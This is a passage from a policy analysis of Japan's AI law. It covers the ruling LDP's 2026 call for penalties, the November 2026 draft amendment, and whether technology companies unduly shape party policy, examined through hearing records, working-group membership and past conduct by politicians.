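The party returned to the question of penalties in April 2026. UPI's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026) described a proposal by the party's AI and web3 Subcommittee responding to concerns about deepfakes and copyright infringement. The subcommittee argued that the law's lack of penalties limited what the government could do about uncooperative operators.

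The final text of White Paper 2.0, in May, gave the further reason that Japan must not have less information in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China, whose governments have broad powers under their AI-related laws. The subcommittee wanted the Cabinet Office to make active use of the existing article while examining penalties.

On the second complaint, the party had become more cautious since 2024, when it asked the government to create a legal framework for the riskiest models. It now asked the Cabinet Office only to keep examining whether operators of AI that serves as vital infrastructure should report on safety. The party was pressing harder for developers to answer officials' questions than for them to provide information without being asked.

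The subcommittee relied on AISI for much of the rest, and renewed its call for a larger and better-funded institute. It also wrote that Japan's AI law had given AISI a legal basis, but the law never mentions the institute. AISI can write guidance and evaluate models, but the law gives it no right to demand access to them. More staff would help it better test the models that developers agree to show it.

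On 14 July 2026 the cabinet adopted *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which committed the government to using Article 16 "in a more agile manner" and to reviewing the law continuously. The government also promised to "fundamentally strengthen" AISI, recruit more technical experts, evaluate advanced models that might threaten national security, and provide more places where people harmed by AI could get advice. The plan set no target for AISI's staff or budget, although Takaichi had already told officials to aim for about 200 people. It also included no promise of penalties, so critics at the time would have had little reason to think that the party's request had succeeded.

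### The amendment of November 2026

The government moved much faster in the autumn. The working group first met on 28 October, heard from six companies on 11 November, and had its outline a week later. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reported that an AI strategy panel set out a draft bill on 27 November, which the government plans to finish soon and submit to parliament. The bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. IT Home's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reported that the government was also considering the danger of AI escaping its operators' control, which the 2025 panels had found no law to address.

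The table compares the party's draft with the law and with the working group's outline, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun described it.

| | Party draft, February 2024 | Law enacted in 2025 | Outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of foundation models | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-performance AI with a certain level of use in Japan |
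| Safety duties | Testing, security for model weights, publishing abilities and limits | None | Measures to keep the AI safe, not yet specified |
| Reporting | Regular reports on compliance | None, beyond the general duty to cooperate | Reports of serious harm and answers to official demands |
| Government powers | Inspections and demands for correction | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
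| Penalties | For breaching duties or orders | None | For breaching reporting duties or orders |

The working group calls its penalties "indirect". A developer that neglected safety would be penalized only if it defied an official demand for a report or an instruction to act, not for the neglect itself. In October, members had also raised the possibility of emergency orders and of penalties for the underlying conduct. The group rejected penalties for the conduct, writing that regulating AI development or use as such would be inappropriate.

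The outline did not give the size of the penalties. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen, or about $628,000, for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections. His article appeared on a small technology site, and the figures may change before the bill reaches parliament. If they are right, the fine would be below the $1 million maximum in American state laws and far below the EU's, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A large developer could easily afford it. The risk of prison might do more to deter its managers, at least those who live in Japan.

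The working group confined the amendment's new duties to cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons such as chemical or biological agents, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. It left other harms to existing laws and guidelines, and it is considering an exemption for specialised services that pose little risk of this kind. An image generator that produces sexual deepfakes would probably fall outside the new rules, so its owner could go on ignoring Article 16 requests without legal penalty. A powerful general-purpose model might be covered, but perhaps only for the listed dangers. Copyright disputes would also fall outside the rules, even though deepfakes and copyright were prominent among the harms for which the party had sought penalties in April.

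Safety advocates have more reason to be pleased, since the outline provides for separate legal duties for the most capable models. But it doesn't go as far as the 2024 draft. It does not list regular reports or the publication of a model's abilities and limits, and it also omits the six-monthly risk reports that Anthropic proposed. How well the final rules answer the second complaint will depend largely on what counts as a safety measure. Requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities before release would answer much of it, while requiring a written safety policy would answer very little.

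The outline would also apply the law to foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent, as the Japanese developer SB Intuitions had requested. Working group members had warned in October that rules the state cannot enforce abroad would burden only domestic companies. The government may still have to rely on publicity and persuasion with companies that have no staff or assets in Japan, because bringing them under the law does not ensure that they would pay a fine.

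## Whether technology companies have too much influence on party policy

The LDP's subcommittee asked for penalties in Japan's AI law after six months of hearings, in which companies spoke far more often than anyone else outside government. A critic could argue that the LDP, which wants Japan to be the world's most AI-friendly country, gets its information mainly from people who sell AI, and that its proposals then become government policy. People who lose work to AI, or are harmed when it goes wrong, have no comparable access.

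Few critics, if any, seem to have made this charge in print against the subcommittee or Hirai by name. Creators and newspapers have mostly attacked the rules rather than the party's choice of guests. The evidence therefore comes from the party's own records and remarks by its politicians, mainly Taira. The programme for his April 2026 talk, *AI & Blockchain*, lists him as the subcommittee's chair, so he was more clearly responsible for its hearings than Hirai was.

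### The "AI-friendly" slogan

The party put the slogan on its 2024 white paper. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted it as the basic concept of its first national AI plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). The Cabinet Office kept it in the second plan the following July. The government's Japanese wording means the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI. That covers developers and users, but not people subjected to others' use of AI, such as job applicants rejected by a program or actors whose voices are cloned.

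Both plans pair the slogan with "trustworthy AI". Tanabe's *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) compares that idea with the OECD's AI principles and finds a strong emphasis on human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety. The government's stated aims are therefore broader than the slogan.

Business leaders have been more enthusiastic about AI than the public. Mikitani (2026), who runs the large internet company Rakuten, welcomed the absence of stringent rules and penalties in *Japan's AI optimism translates into AI-friendly policies* and described "marked optimism" about AI in Japan. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* instead describes strikingly pessimistic Japanese opinion, based on surveys of over 23,000 adults in 32 countries, about 1,000 of them Japanese, which Stanford University published in its 2025 AI Index. The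 surveys are better evidence of public opinion than one executive's impression, and they suggest that "AI-friendly" describes the outlook of politicians and companies more than that of voters.

Some in the industry find the slogan too vague. Miku Hirano, who runs the company Cinnamon AI, told the government's growth strategy council that the goal came with no numerical target for AI use. The council's papers cited a usage rate of 19.1%, but that counted everyone who had ever tried AI. She proposed counting people who use it at work at least three times a week, and those who use it ten times a day and feel they work more efficiently. Her criticism of the 19.1% figure is fair, though a target for frequent use would also suit companies that sell AI.

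### Who spoke at the hearings

An annex to the Liberal Democratic Party's White Paper 2.0 lists 26 meetings between 23 October 2025 and 23 April 2026. The table shows how many of them included each kind of speaker. Many meetings had several kinds, so the rows overlap.

| Speakers | Meetings |
|---|---|
| Companies or business associations | 15 |
| Ministries, agencies or local government | 15 |
| University academics | 4 |
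| Creators' or rights holders' groups | 1 |
| Consumer or civil liberties groups | 0 |

The company row includes any meeting with at least one speaker from a business or a trade association. Law firms, think tanks and a consortium that promotes women's employment through digital technology don't count as companies. Nomura Research Institute does because, despite its name, it sells consulting and computer services. Companies spoke at 15 of the 24 meetings that had outside speakers, and two other meetings had none.

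This doesn't quite support the claim that the party hears "mainly" from people who sell AI. Public officials spoke as often as companies did, and some of the companies were in other businesses. Visa and a stablecoin issuer discussed payments, and Honda discussed vehicles. Companies that make or sell AI models or software spoke at about nine meetings. They included Anthropic, NTT, Google, Sakana AI, Palantir and TikTok, and Google DeepMind staff appeared twice. The imbalance between companies and the people their products affect is much clearer. When the subcommittee discussed work in the AI era, it heard from an economist and the labour ministry but not from a trade union.

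Some of the sessions also seem to have resembled sales presentations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed responsible AI in October 2025, but his agenda also covered the company's products and its strategy for the Japanese market. NTT's research marketing division presented the company's language model, tsuzumi, under a title about protecting "Japan's intelligence at low cost". Politicians can learn a lot from such sessions, but the speakers have little reason to dwell on their products' faults.

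The list does not show what anyone achieved by attending. TikTok came in February 2026 to answer for Seedance 2.0, which suggests scrutiny more than favour. The annex covers only the subcommittee and the AI-related meetings of the digital headquarters, so creators may have spoken to other party bodies, and companies may have met politicians privately, without appearing in it.

The companies that did attend also wanted different things. NTT was promoting a fully domestic model, while Google and Anthropic sell foreign ones. The subcommittee recommended using the world's best technology while avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company. Google and Anthropic may have preferred the first part of that recommendation to the second.

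There is little sign of independent safety expertise. The director of AISI spoke in November 2025, but about strengthening her institute. Koichi Takahashi of Keio University, who also heads a Japanese AI alignment group, took part too, but in a session on data centres. In 2024, by contrast, the project team had met Yoshua Bengio while preparing that year's white paper.

### The working group

The seven outside members of the subcommittee's working group are easier to connect with its proposals, because working group members drafted the party's 2024 outline of an AI law. Four of the current outside members are attorneys: Atsushi Okada of Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, Keiji Tonomura and Togo Kitajima of Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, and Ryo Matsukura, who runs the AI company AVILEN. The others are Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University; Kota Umeda, a researcher at the Institute of Geoeconomics;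 and Hisashi Asanuma, a former senior official at the Digital Agency.

No member comes from a creators', consumer or labour organisation. Lawyers at large commercial firms are also likely to know companies' problems better than a freelance illustrator's. But Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, despite their professional backgrounds, helped draft rules in 2024 that were much harsher than those the government enacted.

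Those three also sat on government panels, as did Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), the minutes of an AI Strategy Council meeting, lists him as chair. Matsuo spoke to the party's subcommittee the following February. So when the government adopts a party proposal, it may partly be taking advice it has already heard from the same people.

A panel on AI policy can include consumer groups as well as technology companies. By August 2026 the Internal Affairs Ministry's panel on AI governance included Tamayo Kimura of the Housewives' Federation, a consumer group, and the head of a group concerned with older people and technology. The ministry's membership list also includes staff from Google, Amazon Web Services, SoftBank and Rakuten. A seat does not guarantee influence, but it gives consumers a chance to object before officials settle a proposal.

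### Taira on how proposals become policy

Taira has made the second half of the charge, that party proposals become policy, easier to believe. On 26 April 2026, he told an invitation-only summit in Tokyo, whose audience included many investors and people from start-ups, "When I create a PT [party project team], it almost becomes national policy", according to a machine translation of the organiser's press release, PR Times' *Former Digital Minister Masaaki Taira* (2026).

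Taira then explained the timetable. He said February and March are the time to "plant policy ideas". The party's teams finish their proposals by late April, the LDP combines them into a growth strategy around the end of May, and the government publishes its own version two or three weeks later. He advised his listeners to read the party's white papers as they came out, because they would probably become policy.

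Taira was promoting his own record, and the papers he recommended are public. But his timetable makes the order of the hearings matter more. Companies spoke at six of the subcommittee's eight meetings in February and March. The session with creators' and rights holders' groups was on 16 April, a week before the subcommittee met to finish the white paper. These groups may still have had some effect. Groups worried about AI voices spoke that day, and the final paper addressed the protection of performers' voices.

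The government does not always adopt the party's proposals. It dropped the toughest parts of the 2024 draft. If companies helped to weaken the law, they may have done so through ministries and government panels rather than the party.

In Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026), an interview about Anthropic's model Mythos, Taira said the party had built "relationships of trust" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He added that Japan, unlike the EU with its extensive regulation, aimed to be the most AI-friendly country. He seemed to regard light regulation as one reason the companies would cooperate. A government with such relationships could hesitate to impose a rule the companies disliked, for fear of losing early warnings about dangerous models.

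Even so, he had a good reason for wanting the companies involved. Japanese banks needed to prepare for attacks using models like Mythos, and nobody could tell the government more about Mythos than its developer. Taira also said that the risks had spread into diplomacy and security, beyond what companies could judge, and that the prime minister's office needed to work with the White House.

According to Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026), Hirai told a conference near Tokyo in June that technology companies were putting some six to seven trillion yen into AI data centres in Japan, and credited the country's AI-friendly approach. The figure is his own estimate, and investment in data centres also depends on electricity, land and nearby customers. In the same speech he warned of biological weapons and of humans losing control of AI, and called for international rules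 that included China. He feared that if only the West tightened its rules, other countries would gain an advantage. This is a serious argument about competition, but companies can also use it to resist almost any national rule.

### What the party proposed

The party's proposals should consistently suit technology companies if those companies dictate its policy, but the record is mixed. The American think tank CSIS, in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, treated two publications from the first half of 2024 as strong signs that Japan was heading for more comprehensive regulation. One was a concept paper from February, when the party's working group presented its draft law. The party was already meeting AI companies by then.

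The 2026 request for penalties is also evidence against the claim that technology companies have simply captured party policy. It is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a large developer that already answers officials' letters would lose little if the penalties were introduced.

Other parts of White Paper 2.0 better support the claim that technology companies have too much influence. The subcommittee proposed a new commission to review laws and guidelines across all ministries, starting from the national strategies for growth and international standards and aligning regulation with them. That order would make it easier to remove rules that slow companies down than to add rules that protect customers. The subcommittee also rejected creators' demand for permission before training, but the party had relied on Article 30-4 long before these hearings, so the hearings cannot explain its position.

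The party's most useful answer is its plan to give the state more expertise, because officials who can test a model themselves depend less on its developer's account. The subcommittee wanted a larger AISI, more than twice as many staff in the Cabinet Office's AI policy office, and stronger government enforcement of Japan's AI law. It also asked for more public advice desks for people harmed by AI, although it had not heard from any consumer group.

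### Hirai, NEC and NTT

The reports about Hirai's own dealings with technology companies date from 2021 and concern procurement and his conduct in office, not rules for AI. That April, as the minister preparing to launch the Digital Agency, he told officials that to bring down the cost of a health app for foreign visitors to the Tokyo Olympics, they "would be better off threatening" its developers, which included the electronics company NEC. Yeni Şafak, citing the news agency Kyodo, described a recording in which he said that he would "never place an order with NEC" if it complained. Political opponents called this an abuse of power.

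The Japan Times (2021) reported on 11 June that Hirai admitted giving the instruction. He said he was determined to eliminate wasteful public spending, but added, "my comments were inappropriate, and I would like to be careful from now on." The episode raises a question about fair treatment of suppliers, but it is poor evidence that suppliers controlled him.

The meals with NTT are more relevant to the charge. The telecommunications group paid for Hirai to dine with its executives on 2 October and 4 December 2020, while a subsidiary was supplying software to the Cabinet Secretariat. Hirai had said that he paid his share, but in September 2021 the Digital Agency disclosed that he had done so only that June, after he learned that a weekly magazine was preparing a story, according to The Japan Times (2021). He said he would voluntarily return a month's salary. NTT apologised for its poor understanding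 of the ethics code, and the agency cut the pay of its second-ranking official, who had accepted three meals.

Another NTT subsidiary, NTT Communications, led the group of companies that won the Olympic app contract in January 2021. Hirai commissioned an outside inquiry into the contract. Toshiya Natori and three other lawyers (2021) found no evidence that Hirai had taken part in choosing the companies or their subcontractors, and wrote that officials had reported to him late and very inadequately. The lawyers relied on voluntary cooperation, and many emails had been lost. They cautioned that their findings were not a complete basis for deciding anyone's legal responsibility.

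The evidence above does not show whether technology companies have given money to Hirai or the party. Companies in Japan may donate to political parties and their local branches, which must report their income every year. A claim that donations shaped AI policy would need evidence from those reports, and evidence linking the money to a particular decision.

The inquiry's findings about officials matter more for the party's current plans. The government's IT office had about 100 full-time civil servants and 130 part-time staff, some on secondment from companies. Its staff let a software company's president help write the specifications for the app, though he had no duty of confidentiality. His company later became a subcontractor. The lawyers found no leak of secret information and no advantage to his company, but they called the arrangement improper because it could damage public trust in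 the bidding. In White Paper 2.0, the subcommittee proposed a government team drawn from the public and private sectors to direct the spread of AI, but included no conflict-of-interest rules for the team's members.
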